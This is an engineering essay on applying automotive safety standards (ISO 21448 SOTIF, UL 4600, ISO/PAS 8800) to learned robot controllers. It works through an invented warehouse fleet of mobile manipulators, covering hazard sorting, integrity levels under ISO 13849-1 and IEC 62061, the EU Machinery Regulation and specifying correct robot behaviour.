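# Adapting automotive SOTIF, UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 to learned robot controllers

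## Three automotive safety documents and the learned robots they might be applied to

Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is the part of safety engineering concerned with machines that injure people even though every component works as designed. The car industry developed it for driver assistance and automated driving, where software can misinterpret a street scene even though no sensor, wire or processor has failed. Robots with learned controllers can misinterpret a workplace in the same way. ISO 21448, UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 are relevant to this problem, but their committees wrote them mainly for road vehicles. Anyone making or judging a safety argument for a robot must therefore work out which parts still apply and which need replacing.

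The example from here on is an invented warehouse with 20 wheeled mobile manipulators, which are robots with an arm on a driving base. Each drives at up to 1.5 m/s, about a brisk walking pace, in aisles where people also work. The robots pick goods using a learned policy, a model trained on demonstrations or by reinforcement learning to turn sensor input into motion. Each robot operates 4,000 hours a year, for a fleet total of 80,000 robot-hours a year.

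Suppose a worker in a brown glove reaches into a bin to free a jammed carton just as a robot arrives for its next pick. The robot's policy has handled thousands of brown parcels and treats the glove as another one, so the gripper closes on the hand with its normal force. Technicians later find nothing to repair, because the camera delivered a sharp image, the computer ran the model correctly and the motors moved as commanded.

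Suppose instead that the camera had frozen and kept sending a picture from two seconds earlier, when no hand was in the bin. The worker would suffer the same injury, but the cause would be a broken part. A new camera would make the machine work as designed again, though it would not fix the problem with the glove. Functional safety is the engineering work that deals with broken parts and faulty code. In cars it follows the ISO 26262 series, while robots have their own machinery standards.

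### ISO 21448 and the chain from insufficiency to harm

The road vehicles committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) produced ISO 21448, which defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies (ISO, 2022). A functional insufficiency can be a gap in the specification, such as an adaptive cruise control whose designers never fully specified the distance to the car in front, or a performance limit, such as a sensor's range. ISO acknowledges that both could be called systematic faults. However, the ISO 26262 series assumes that the intended functionality is safe and addresses deviations from it, and the glove case involved no such deviation.

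The standard traces harm through a chain of causes. The chain starts with an insufficiency, which may lie dormant for years until a triggering condition, a specific circumstance in a scenario, activates it. If the insufficiency is in one element of the system, that element produces a wrong output, called an output insufficiency. Alone or together with wrong outputs elsewhere, this contributes to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle. Harm follows only if the scenario also exposes someone to the hazard and nobody gains control of the situation in time. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The weak classification is the insufficiency, and whatever made that sign look like a vehicle is the triggering condition.

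The glove example fits this chain. The policy cannot reliably distinguish brown gloves from brown parcels (the insufficiency). When a gloved hand enters the bin during a pick (the triggering condition), the policy commands a grasp (the output insufficiency) and the gripper closes on a person (the hazardous behaviour). The worker cannot pull free and is harmed. Each link can be addressed differently, so the team could add gloved hands to the training data, keep people away from bins during picks, cap the gripping force, or make the fingers give way when someone pulls.

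Human error can enter the chain at two places. Direct misuse can set off the hazardous behaviour, so ISO treats it as a potential triggering condition. For example, a supervisor might send a warehouse robot into an aisle outside its operational design domain (the conditions in which it is designed to operate). Indirect misuse doesn't trigger the behaviour but makes the outcome harder to control or more severe, as when a worker wearing headphones misses the robot's warning tone. Sabotage and deliberate alteration are out of scope. The division between direct and indirect misuse is newer than the rest of the idea. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), the specification that preceded the standard, listed foreseeable misuse alongside functional insufficiency in its definition of SOTIF, as a second source of hazards.

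ISO 21448 also sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know of a scenario and whether the machine behaves hazardously in it. Developers shrink the known hazardous area by changing the design, and the unknown hazardous area by searching for the scenarios in it, which then become known. Known scenarios that are not hazardous can support a decision to release the machine, while unknown ones that are not hazardous cause no injuries but can't be used as evidence. The brown glove scenario was unknown and hazardous until the accident made it known. If retraining works and tests confirm it, the scenario will become known and not hazardous.

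The invented fleet shows why the unknown hazardous area is the hard one. Suppose a glove leads to a grasp once in 100,000 robot-hours on average, at a constant rate. The fleet would then average 0.8 such events a year, and the chance of a year without one would be e^−0.8, or about 45%. The operator could therefore learn very little about gloves from a first year without such an event.

The clauses of the standard arrange the work in roughly the order in which a team would do it:

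- Clause 5 covers specification and design.
- Clause 6 identifies hazards, evaluates their risk and sets acceptance criteria, the levels of residual risk that the developer will tolerate.
- Clause 7 looks for insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them, and Clause 8 for modifications that reduce the risk. Clause 8 also feeds changes back into the specification, so the process is a loop.
- Clause 9 plans verification and validation, Clause 10 evaluates known scenarios and Clause 11 unknown ones.
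- Clause 12 leads to a recommendation on release, and Clause 13 covers the operation phase.

Clause 13 is an addition of 2022. The same revision extended the scope to every level of driving automation.

ISO 21448 applies to functions whose safety depends on situational awareness derived from complex sensors and processing algorithms. A warehouse picker fits that description, but the standard covers only electrical and electronic systems in series production road vehicles, excluding mopeds. (It also excludes cybersecurity, hazards that come directly from the technology, such as eye damage from a laser scanner, and established functions such as airbags.) A robot maker therefore cannot straightforwardly claim conformity. However, nothing in the causal chain depends on a road, so a maker can borrow the reasoning and say openly that it has done so.

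Other industries have started to adapt SOTIF formally. ISO's committee draft *Earth moving machinery — Safety of the intended functionality* would establish SOTIF principles for excavators and similar machines.

### UL 4600 and the safety case without a pass mark

UL 4600 sets criteria for judging a safety argument, whereas ISO 21448 organises activities. Underwriters Laboratories, an American safety organisation, developed UL 4600 with the autonomy-safety company Edge Case Research and published it in April 2020. Its central requirement is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the warehouse, the top claim might be that the fleet is acceptably safe for picking among trained staff. A claim beneath it might be that no grasp can injure a hand, argued from a force limit and supported by force measurements.

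UL 4600 helps teams avoid gaps by providing long lists of topics, called prompt elements. Each clause states a requirement followed by a set of prompts, which are graded as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. Some work products, such as a hazard log, are compulsory, but teams are mostly free to choose how they produce them and what development process they follow. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit and a member of the panel that approved the standard, told Mobility Engineering: "You can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it."

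According to UL, UL 4600 contains no pass/fail criteria for safety and sets no acceptable level of risk. Assessors, who may be independent or on the developer's own staff, check whether the safety case is reasonably complete and well formed. The framework is easy to adapt to robots because it has no road-accident figures to remove. But a safety case could look well formed even if it argues for a badly chosen risk level, so the robot maker has to find an acceptable level elsewhere and defend it.

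Whether UL 4600 already covers robots depends on the edition. The first edition, Underwriters Laboratories' *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), described itself as a general framework for autonomous systems that used light road vehicles as its concrete example. It said that many of its prompts would suit other machines, but that no specific attempt had been made to supply prompts for them. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), appears narrower because its scope is safety arguments for "vehicles that can operate in an autonomous mode". UL's general description still mentions mining, agriculture and small drones, and UL expects later product standards to tailor UL 4600 to specialised uses. Under the current wording, at least the base of a mobile manipulator probably counts as a vehicle, but an arm bolted to a bench does not.

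UL 4600 assumes that the machine operates without a human supervisor, and it excludes the risk that human operators add or remove by driving or monitoring. If the invented warehouse employed remote staff to take over difficult picks, their errors would have to be handled outside the standard. ISO 21448 does cover remote operation where it can lead to hazards.

However, the unit assessed under UL 4600 is broad, which suits robots. The standard uses "item" to mean the vehicle and any infrastructure, services and support processes its safety relies on. In a warehouse, the item would include the fleet-management software, the wireless network and the people who clean the cameras.

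### ISO/PAS 8800 and the learned component

Neither of these documents goes far into how to build a trustworthy machine-learning model. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers that. ISO published it in December 2024 as a Publicly Available Specification, a form that needs less consensus than a full standard and can be issued faster. The specification applies to safety-related systems that use AI technology in series production road vehicles, again excluding mopeds. It addresses undesired vehicle behaviour caused by output insufficiencies, systematic errors or random hardware errors in the AI elements. It focuses on machine learning but does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks.

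The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 states that AI has too many applications and changes too quickly for detailed requirements on process or product to be possible. The specification therefore concentrates on principles for a project-specific assurance argument, which is a reasoned case that the AI elements meet safety requirements. Its clauses cover deriving those requirements, managing datasets, testing, analysing errors and monitoring the system in operation.

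ISO/PAS 8800 deliberately omits hazard analysis, which ISO leaves to the vehicle-level work under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, the two standards that the specification extends for AI. A robot maker who used ISO/PAS 8800 alone would have a careful method for deriving requirements but no hazards to derive them from. The specification also adapts parts of ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions that is not specific to any sector, including its treatment of safety properties, virtual and physical testing, and redundant architectures. Those parts should transfer to robots more easily than the ones that assume a vehicle.

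### Current editions and drafts

All three documents were in force in early October 2026, and ISO had decided to revise its two. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) has been at stage 90.92 since 14 October 2025, and ISO/PAS 8800 since 10 February 2026. ISO's *International harmonized stage codes* defines 90.92 as the stage for a published document that ISO intends to revise.

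| Document | Current edition | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | First edition, June 2022 | Working draft under study since July 2026 |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, March 2023 | Committee active |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First edition, December 2024 | Two parts of a successor registered in October 2026 |

The new ISO 21448 is the further along of the two. Study of a working draft began on 3 July 2026, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2026), and the standard must still go through a committee draft, a ballot and formal approval before publication. The scope in the project entry is the same as in the 2022 text and still refers to road vehicles.

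On 7 October 2026, ISO registered two projects for full International Standards to succeed ISO/PAS 8800, after abandoning two proposals for further PAS parts. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will hold definitions and concepts. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will hold general requirements that do not depend on a particular AI technology or application. This may make them easier to adapt to robots, although Part 2, like ISO/PAS 8800, covers only road vehicles. A separate technical report will apply the existing specification to cars, and DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026) lists it as begun in June.

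UL 4600 has changed mostly to accommodate trucks. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published*, a panel had begun a separate trucking standard but concluded that trucks and cars did not differ enough to justify one. The third edition then added trucking examples. No comparable decision exists for manipulators, which plainly differ from cars more than trucks do. The UL 4600 committee remains active, and the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's notice *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced a public committee meeting for 23 April 2026.

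A safety case written now should give the year of each document it cites, because clause numbers may change. Robot makers have little reason to wait for the revisions, since neither ISO project is certain to cover robots.

### What a learned robot controller is

A conventional industrial robot repeats motions that a programmer has specified. In a learned policy, a neural network produces the motion, and training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside it. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers mostly from aerospace, rail and car companies, explains that data determine what a learned component does, rather than instructions as in classical software. An inspector can read every line of code that runs the network and still not know how the robot will respond to a particular object, such as a glove.

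Imitation learning is the most direct way to train a policy. A person steers the robot by remote control through many picks while a computer records the camera images and the person's commands. Training then adjusts the network until its command for each recorded image is close to the person's. This is a form of supervised learning, which Delseny and colleagues describe as using pairs (x_i, u_i) of inputs and correct decisions to find a function h_θ, with adjustable parameters θ, that is as close as possible to the true function.

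Their account of how h_θ can miss that target matters for SOTIF because it describes three kinds of error that can occur when nothing is broken. The chosen type of network may be unable to represent the right behaviour (approximation error). The training set is only a sample of possible inputs, so the best function for the sample may be wrong elsewhere (estimation error). Training may also stop at a worse function than the data allowed (optimisation error). If no demonstrator ever worked beside a gloved hand, the warehouse accident looks like estimation error. Robots add a difficulty that a plain image classifier does not have, because a policy's own motion changes what its cameras see next. One slightly wrong movement can bring the arm to a position that no demonstrator visited, where the next command is even less reliable.

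In reinforcement learning the robot tries actions, usually in simulation, and training favours those that bring more reward over time. The designers express their intentions through the reward, and may leave something important out. A reward for picks per hour with no penalty for contact with people has, in SOTIF terms, an insufficiency of specification. There is also less guidance for reinforcement learning than for supervised learning. Delseny and colleagues confined their analysis to supervised learning on a fixed dataset, as a reasonable first step towards certification, and the detailed part of ISO/PAS 8800 on deriving requirements also concerns supervised learning.

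Vision-language-action models take camera images and a plain-language instruction, such as "put the blue box in the left bin", and output motion commands. Developers typically start with a network trained on very large amounts of images and text, then train it further on robot demonstrations, sometimes followed by reinforcement learning. These models can handle objects that don't appear in any demonstration. However, the wording of the instruction becomes part of the scenario, so an ambiguous phrase can be a triggering condition. The company that installs the robot can also rarely inspect the original network's training data.

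A driving stack of the traditional kind looks quite different inside. Perception software turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds, a planner uses the list to choose a path, and a controller steers and brakes along it. ISO 21448 reflects this design: it presents a sense-plan-act model, and Clause 10 has separate parts for verifying sensing, planning and actuation. Engineers can compare the object list with what was really on the road, then give the planner a correct list and see whether it chooses well. (Some newer driving systems also use a single network from camera to trajectory, so the contrast is with the modular design and not with cars as such.)

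Many learned policies turn images directly into motion without producing a list of objects. Any internal representation of a "parcel" or a "hand" is spread across the network in a form that nobody specified. If engineers say the policy mistook a glove for a parcel, they are inferring that from its behaviour, and the log may contain no label to confirm it. They can still test the camera and the motors separately, but sensing and planning merge into one element, which they have to judge by the motion it produces across many scenes.

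## Sorting hazards between machinery standards and SOTIF analysis

A team that sorts a robot's hazards by type of injury will soon get stuck, because the same injury can need different methods, as with the brown glove and the frozen camera. Sorting by cause works better. For each way in which the robot could hurt someone, the team asks what has to go wrong:

- Nothing has to go wrong, because the intended motion is itself dangerous, as when an arm passes close to a shelf.
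- A part has to break, or the software has to contain a fault.
- The robot has to misjudge a situation, or meet one that its designers left out, with every part working.

Machinery standards have mature methods for dangerous motion and faults. They also require the manufacturer to deal with situations the controller misjudges, but they give much less help with finding those situations, so the team needs SOTIF analysis for that.

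### Risk assessment under ISO 12100 and ISO 10218

ISO 12100 is the general standard for assessing the risks of machines. The manufacturer defines the limits of the machine (its uses, users, space and lifetime), identifies the hazards, estimates and evaluates each risk, and reduces the risks that are too high. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) explains that a safer design comes before guards and protective devices, and both come before information for the user. For the brown glove, the team should consider weaker, softer fingers before a light curtain across the bin, and a light curtain before a sticker telling staff to keep their hands out.

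The ISO 10218 series adds detail for industrial robots. Part 1 of ISO's *Robotics* (2025) covers the robot itself, which counts as partly completed machinery. Part 2 covers the finished application that an integrator builds by combining the robot with tools, software and a site. Where either part differs from ISO 12100, the robot standard takes precedence. But the 2025 edition relies on ISO 12100 more heavily than its predecessor did. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2011 text of Part 1 listed six areas that a risk assessment had to consider, such as unexpected start-up. The 2025 text replaces these with a single requirement to assess the robot's risks in accordance with ISO 12100.

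Part 2 covers hazards in intended use and under specified conditions of misuse that the integrator can reasonably foresee. ISO acknowledges that no list could include every significant hazard, because their sources are often unique to one application. Both parts also assume that only working adults are present in the workplace.

ISO 10218-2 also does not cover mobility hazards when an arm sits on a mobile platform, as in the warehouse. The team can use ISO 10218 for the arm and ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, for the base. It will probably have to work out for itself the hazards that arise only when the two are combined, such as tipping over when the base brakes while the arm is extended with a heavy carton.

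### Setting and meeting an integrity level

Some protective measures work only if a control system acts correctly. For example, a laser scanner may have to stop the base when someone steps in front of it, or a monitor may have to cut the power when the arm moves too fast. Control functions whose failure would raise the risk are called safety functions. ISO 13849-1 grades them in performance levels (PL a to PL e), and IEC 62061 grades them in safety integrity levels (SIL 1 to SIL 3). The higher the risk, the more reliable the function has to be. *Functional safety*, a guide by the safety controls maker Pilz, mentions a failed attempt to merge the two standards. However, their current editions allow a subsystem developed under one to be used under the other.

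ISO 13849-1 offers a decision tree, called a risk graph, for setting the level. The designer chooses between slight and serious injury, between rare and frequent (or long) exposure, and between harm that is possible to avoid and harm that is hardly possible to avoid. Serious injury with frequent exposure leads to PL d if avoidance is possible and PL e if it is hardly possible. IEC 62061 uses a scoring matrix to assign a SIL.

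Robot integrators seldom have to start from the graph, because an annex to ISO 10218-2:2025 gives default levels for individual functions. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of the robotics committee, lists some of them. A protective stop and the function that holds a robot to reduced speed (at most 250 mm/s) both need PL d or SIL 2. An emergency stop needs only PL c or SIL 1. The integrator may depart from a default after a more comprehensive risk assessment, but this requires more documentation.

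Part 1 also sets a lower level for weak robots, requiring PL b or SIL 1 for Class I and PL d or SIL 2 for Class II. Hartmann and colleagues report that a Class I manipulator must weigh no more than 10 kg, exert no more than 50 N and move no faster than 250 mm/s. An arm at that speed takes four seconds to travel a metre, which is probably too slow for a warehouse picker, so the invented robots would be in Class II.

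To meet a level, the designer must show that dangerous failures are rare enough. The usual measure is PFHd, which KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* spells out as the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. PL d and SIL 2 both correspond to a PFHd of at least 10^−7 and less than 10^−6. The designer adds up the values along the chain that carries out the function:

PFHd (function) = PFHd (sensor) + PFHd (logic) + PFHd (actuator)

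With invented values of 3 × 10^−7, 1 × 10^−7 and 2 × 10^−7, the total is 6 × 10^−7, which is low enough for PL d. The designer must also consider the architecture (such as whether one fault can disable the function), how many dangerous faults the self-tests detect, and whether a single event could disable both channels of a redundant design. Both standards add requirements on software and validation.

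Suppose each robot in the fleet has one protective stop with a dangerous failure rate at the top of the PL d range, 10^−6 per hour. The 20 robots would average 10^−6 × 80,000 = 0.08 dangerous failures a year, or one every 12.5 years. A failure would lead to injury only if someone needed the stop before anyone noticed that it had failed.

### Why a reliable function can be the wrong one

If the scanner on the hypothetical robot sweeps a horizontal plane 20 cm above the floor, it detects the legs of a person walking down the aisle, and the base stops. It misses a person leaning over from the next aisle to reach into the bin, because only their arm is near the robot, at chest height. The robot will keep moving even if the scanner, the logic and the brakes all meet PL d, because nobody specified that it should react to an arm.

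This is how the calculation is meant to work. Both standards cover systematic faults, such as design errors, as well as parts that wear out. However, IEC 61508, the parent standard of IEC 62061, defines the relevant grade (systematic capability) in terms of confidence that an element meets its SIL for the specified safety function. Omitting the arm from the specification therefore doesn't lower the grade.

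The standards' formulas don't fit misjudged scenes either. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), a set of guidelines for applying the two standards, states that all their formulas assume an exponential distribution, which means that a component has a constant chance of failing in each hour, whatever is happening around it. That is a reasonable model for electronics. The assumed rate of glove accidents, 10^−5 an hour, is ten times the upper limit for PL d, but no PFHd calculation would include it, since no part fails. The rate also depends on the robot's surroundings, so it could jump on the day the warehouse replaced its white gloves with brown ones.

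Integrity levels matter in the glove case once the team has chosen a remedy. If the team caps the gripping force, the cap is a safety function and needs a PL or SIL. SOTIF analysis helps the team decide what the function must do and in which scenes, and the machinery standards determine how reliably it must do it.

### The dispute over a missing counterpart

People who move between the car and machinery industries often conclude that machinery has no counterpart to ISO 21448. *When Automotive Safety Meets Machinery Safety*, written by three engineers at the consultancy Reynolds & Moore and published by the automation trade association A3, takes a mild form of this view. According to the paper, the car industry has formalised the analysis of performance limitations through structured guidance, while industrial sectors are still adapting their standards and interpret them case by case. The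 consultancy sells help with this transition, but others make similar observations. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Physical AI Takes Functional Safety Cues From Automotive*, Rajesh Velegalati of the design-software company Keysight EDA says the rules are more defined for cars than for robots.

A machinery engineer can reply that ISO 12100 never needed a SOTIF supplement because it covers hazards whatever their cause, along with reasonably foreseeable misuse, while ISO 26262 is confined to malfunctions. A manufacturer who ignored the glove because no part had failed would be misapplying ISO 12100. For cases where a working sensor fails to detect someone, the engineer can also point to IEC TS 62998-1, a technical specification for sensors that protect people.

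The reply is right about scope, and ISO has even applied the ISO 12100 process to learned components in ISO/TR 22100-5, a technical report on machine learning in machinery. But the report covers only applications designed to act within specific limits (ISO, 2021). It excludes applications where machine learning can act beyond those limits with unpredictable effects, as well as safety systems that use AI, such as safety-related sensors. The guidance therefore does not cover the cases in which a policy that meets unfamiliar objects is difficult to assess.

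IEC TS 62998-1 partly fills the role of the SOTIF counterpart that machinery standards are said to lack. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) is turning it into a full standard, with a draft titled *Varnost strojev* (2026) (Slovenian for "safety of machinery"). The draft is meant to fill a gap in the generic standards IEC 61508, IEC 62061 and ISO 13849, which, according to IEC, give too little guidance on preventing sensors from missing the specified object under certain environmental conditions. Such failures can put people at intolerable risk. *Varnost strojev* asks developers to define the classes of object that a sensor must detect, their physical properties and the environmental influences on detection. It also limits how often the environment may cause a loss of detection and covers distinguishing people from other objects. A companion specification, IEC's *Safety of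 machinery* (2023), covers the materials of those objects and interference from things around them.

A developer of a glove detector could use all of this, with two restrictions. The draft defines a loss of detection as a failure to detect within the limits of use that the manufacturer has specified, so a missed detection outside those limits does not count. The draft also covers only sensors and sensor systems, so a learned policy that chooses a harmful motion after receiving a perfect image falls outside the definition.

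So the machinery standards do require dealing with functional insufficiencies, and they offer part of a method for sensors. They lack three things needed to deal with the policy as a whole.

SOTIF analysis adds, among other things, a method for finding triggering conditions, set out in Clause 7 of ISO 21448. ISO 12100 requires the manufacturer to identify hazards and hazardous events, which is enough for a press or a saw, whose dangerous motions are few and visible. But it gives no procedure for discovering that brown leather, poor light and a half-empty bin together cause a network to falsely detect a parcel.

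Machinery standards also do not address unknown scenarios. Their category of foreseeable misuse covers only what a person can foresee. ISO 21448 has developers estimate the residual risk from hazardous scenarios they have not found (subclause 11.3). ISO 12100 includes the probability of a hazardous event as an element of risk, but gives no way to estimate it when the event is unknown.

The last is a criterion for residual risk from insufficiencies. ISO 12100 requires adequate risk reduction but gives no number. The numbers in PL and SIL cover failures of safety functions. The draft IEC standard comes closest with its limits on loss of detection, but these apply to a sensor, not to the behaviour of a whole robot. ISO 21448 doesn't provide a number for robots either, but it requires the developer to set an acceptance criterion.

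### Projects that may narrow the gap

The vote on the IEC draft closed on 1 May 2026, and the draft's catalogue entry lists September 2027 as the forecast publication date. The revision turns the specification into a full standard and adds rules for using simulation and other models in development, and for hazards caused by security weaknesses. The text may still change, so a safety case should cite the 2019 specification for now.

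The draft SOTIF standard for earth-moving machinery, ISO/CD 6135, goes further because it covers the machine's behaviour. Its committee stage began on 19 May 2026, according to ISO's *Earth moving machinery*, and the working group on the functional safety of control systems is responsible for it. ISO 19014, the sector's existing functional-safety standard, still covers component faults. The draft includes foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. It also applies when someone adapts an existing system to a new operational design domain, a rule that robots would need each time they moved to a different site.

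ISO/CD 6135 excludes machines with self-evolving behaviour or online learning outside the development phase. This would rule out a learned controller that kept training on the job, but not one with fixed parameters. ISO is also working on a companion text about verifying autonomous control systems with techniques from human-factors research, and ISO's *Earth-moving machinery* could also be used for other off-road machinery. Neither draft covers warehouses, but ISO/CD 6135 shows that a committee can add SOTIF to a machinery standard without its road-traffic content, and robot makers could use it as a model.

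### Why ASIL, SIL and PL do not convert

The car industry uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), defined in ISO 26262, which run from A to D. Suppliers often want to reuse an ASIL-rated chip or sensor in a robot, but an ASIL can't simply be converted to a SIL with a lookup table because the two scales are based on different criteria.

| | Cars (ISO 26262) | Machinery (ISO 13849-1) |
|---|---|---|
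| Harm | Severity of the injury | Severity of the injury |
| Time at risk | Exposure: how likely the vehicle is to be in the relevant driving situation | Frequency: how often or how long a person is near the hazard |
| Escape | Controllability: whether the driver or others can act in time | Avoidance: whether the person in danger can get away |

The last row, controllability, causes the most trouble. In a car, it usually refers to a driver's ability to avoid harm by steering or braking. Nobody drives a warehouse robot, so the team must ask whether a worker can avoid the harm. A healthy adult can often step out of the way of a base moving at 1.5 m/s, but a worker whose hand is caught in a closed gripper cannot pull it free. One robot can therefore need different controllability assessments for its arm and its base.

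The grades also lead to different requirements. ISO 26262 suggests a target below 10^−8 per hour for random hardware failures at ASIL D, whereas SIL 3 covers 10^−8 to 10^−7 per hour, so a table that pairs the two hides a difference in their target failure rates. The rules for splitting a requirement between redundant elements and the assumptions about self-tests also differ. A3 gives the example of a sensor designed for a machine moving at up to 2 m/s, which would not suit an application that reaches 67 m/s. The article recommends a formal gap analysis whenever a certified component changes domain.

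PL and SIL are more closely related, since both use PFHd, but they do not correspond one to one. The 2025 robot standards accept SIL 1 as the alternative to PL b for a Class I robot and to PL c for an emergency stop, so a function's SIL 1 rating alone does not determine its equivalent PL.

ISO 21448 does not assign integrity levels. If a team calls the learned policy "PL d" because the protective stop around it is PL d, it is attributing the stop's reliability to the policy.

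### Machine learning under the EU Machinery Regulation

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets the health and safety requirements for machinery in the European Union and will replace the Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work. Older guides give 14 January 2027, but the EU corrected the text in July 2023. IBF Solutions says member states must still allow trade in machines that comply with the old directive and were placed on the market before 20 January 2027.

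Manufacturers can assess the conformity of most machinery themselves, but the Regulation requires third-party assessment for six higher-risk categories. One of these, in the European Parliament's summary, is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A learned detector that recognises people and triggers the protective stop could fall into this category, but a learned picking policy would not do so merely because it is learned, as long as separate functions provide the safety.

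That distinction gives designers a good reason to keep machine learning out of safety functions. They also have a technical reason, because IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2021) leaves the design of complex programmable subsystems outside the scope of IEC 62061. A designer would have to turn to IEC 61508 and to newer documents on AI in safety functions, such as ISO/IEC TR 5469 and TS 22440. But the legal category depends on the component's role, not on how dangerous its mistakes are. A manufacturer could avoid the compulsory assessment by adding a simple stop to a robot whose policy nobody has analysed, and the glove accident would be just as likely if the stop didn't react to hands.

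The scope of "self-evolving" is also uncertain. ISO/CD 6135 uses the phrase alongside online learning, which suggests a system that changes in service, but a regulator could read "partially self-evolving" to include a network that stopped learning before delivery. A manufacturer with a learned safety component should settle this with a notified body, an organisation authorised to carry out the assessment, before finalising the design.

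The 2025 robot standards give some legal support in the meantime. IBF Solutions reports that the EU listed them as harmonised standards under the old directive on 7 September 2026, so a manufacturer who follows them can presume conformity with the requirements they cover. That directive expires four and a half months after the listing. The presumption also does not cover hazards outside the standards' scope, which for a mobile manipulator include the hazards of driving.

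### Sorting six hazards of the mobile manipulator

The table sorts the invented fleet's hazards this way. The causes and measures are examples, and a real team would find many more.

| Hazard | Cause | Method | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm traps a finger against a shelf during a correct pick | Intended motion in a tight space | ISO 12100, with the contact limits in ISO 10218-2 | More clearance, less speed and force |
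| Camera freezes while a hand is in the bin | Broken part | ISO 13849-1 or IEC 62061 | Stop when images are out of date |
| Robot tips when the base brakes with a heavy carton at arm's length | Stability limit of arm and base together | ISO 12100, with ISO 3691-4 for the base | Limit speed while the arm is extended |
| Gripper closes on a brown glove | Policy takes the glove for a parcel | SOTIF analysis | Cap the gripping force, retrain the policy |
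| Scanner misses a worker in a dusty aisle | Sensor limit | IEC TS 62998-1, then SOTIF analysis for dust beyond the specified limits | Drive more slowly, add another type of sensor |
| Supervisor sends a robot into an aisle outside its operational design domain | Foreseeable misuse | ISO 12100 to identify it, SOTIF analysis for what the policy does there | Reject the order in software |

The method for the frozen camera row depends on which part of the system uses the image. If a safety function relies on the camera, an integrity level applies and the designer must set a maximum image age. At 1.5 m/s the base travels 3 m in the two seconds of the earlier example, so the maximum would have to be far less than two seconds. If only the learned policy uses the camera, no safety function has failed and no PL or SIL applies to the camera. Protection must then come from something that doesn't need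 the image, such as the force cap.

Tipping could belong in a different row if the policy determines when the robot reaches. A mechanical calculation can establish which combinations of speed, load and reach are unstable, but not how often the policy will command them. The team could search for scenes that trigger them, but it would probably do better to enforce the speed limit through a separate safety function, which works whatever the policy commands.

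For the same reason, the force cap is preferable to retraining as protection for a gloved hand. ISO 10218-2 sets limits both for contact that clamps a body part and for contact that leaves it free to move away. If the gripper can pick cartons within the limits for a clamped hand, injury becomes much less likely, whether the cause is a glove, a frozen camera or something nobody has thought of. If heavy cartons need more force than that, the cap cannot provide that protection, and the team has to show that the policy will almost never close the gripper on a hand.

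Each measure the team adds goes back into the table as a new entry, because it can fail or be wrong for some scene. For example, a force cap needs a functional-safety entry because its sensor can drift, and a second scanner needs a SOTIF entry because it can miss people even when it is working as designed. If a hazard's cause is in doubt, the team should put the hazard through both analyses so that it isn't left out of each on the assumption that the other covers it.

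## Specifying correct robot behaviour without traffic rules

A robot clearly should not close its gripper on a hand, but much of a warehouse robot's behaviour is harder to judge. If it stops for four seconds with its arm raised over a bin, it may be waiting for a worker to move away, or the policy may have failed to find the carton. The team therefore has to specify correct behaviour before it can look for errors.

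### What traffic law settles for cars

A developer of automated cars starts with much of the specification of correct behaviour already written. Traffic law determines who goes first at a junction, how fast a car may drive and which lane it may use. Other road users have learned the same rules, so the developer can roughly predict what they will do. After an incident, an investigator can compare the recorded motion with the law and conclude that the car ran a red light, regardless of what its software was computing. Where the written rules don't cover a situation, a court can still ask what a careful driver would have done.

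Even so, the law is only part of the specification. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) reports that the self-driving company nuTonomy also had to consider local driving culture and the need for a car to appear natural. Its production software used about 15 rules in a limited operating area. The paper estimates that complete coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including one against scaring farm animals.

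Safe driving sometimes requires breaking a written rule. In *Embodied AI in Action*, a report on a panel at the 2026 SAE World Congress, an automotive engineering conference, Li, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) give the example of a driver who crosses a double yellow line to avoid a hazard. They want regulators to require a transparent hierarchy of principles showing when safety overrides a rule, instead of enforcing every rule rigidly. Robot developers would therefore have to write rules as well as rank them, whereas most of the rules car developers need to rank already exist.

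### What goes wrong without a written answer

Consider three situations in the invented warehouse:

- A robot and a worker with a cart meet head-on in an aisle too narrow for them to pass. Either could back out.
- A worker asks the robot for a knife to open a carton. The robot could offer the handle, put the knife on a shelf or refuse.
- A gripper holding a 12 kg carton has also closed on a worker's fingers. Opening it would free the hand and drop the carton.

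A learned policy will do something in every situation, even if nobody has decided what it should do. If half the demonstrators backed out of an aisle and half waited, the policy may do either, depending on details that nobody chose. Every unwritten convention is therefore an insufficiency of specification. A robot with an arm depends on many such conventions because it handles objects as well as driving around them.

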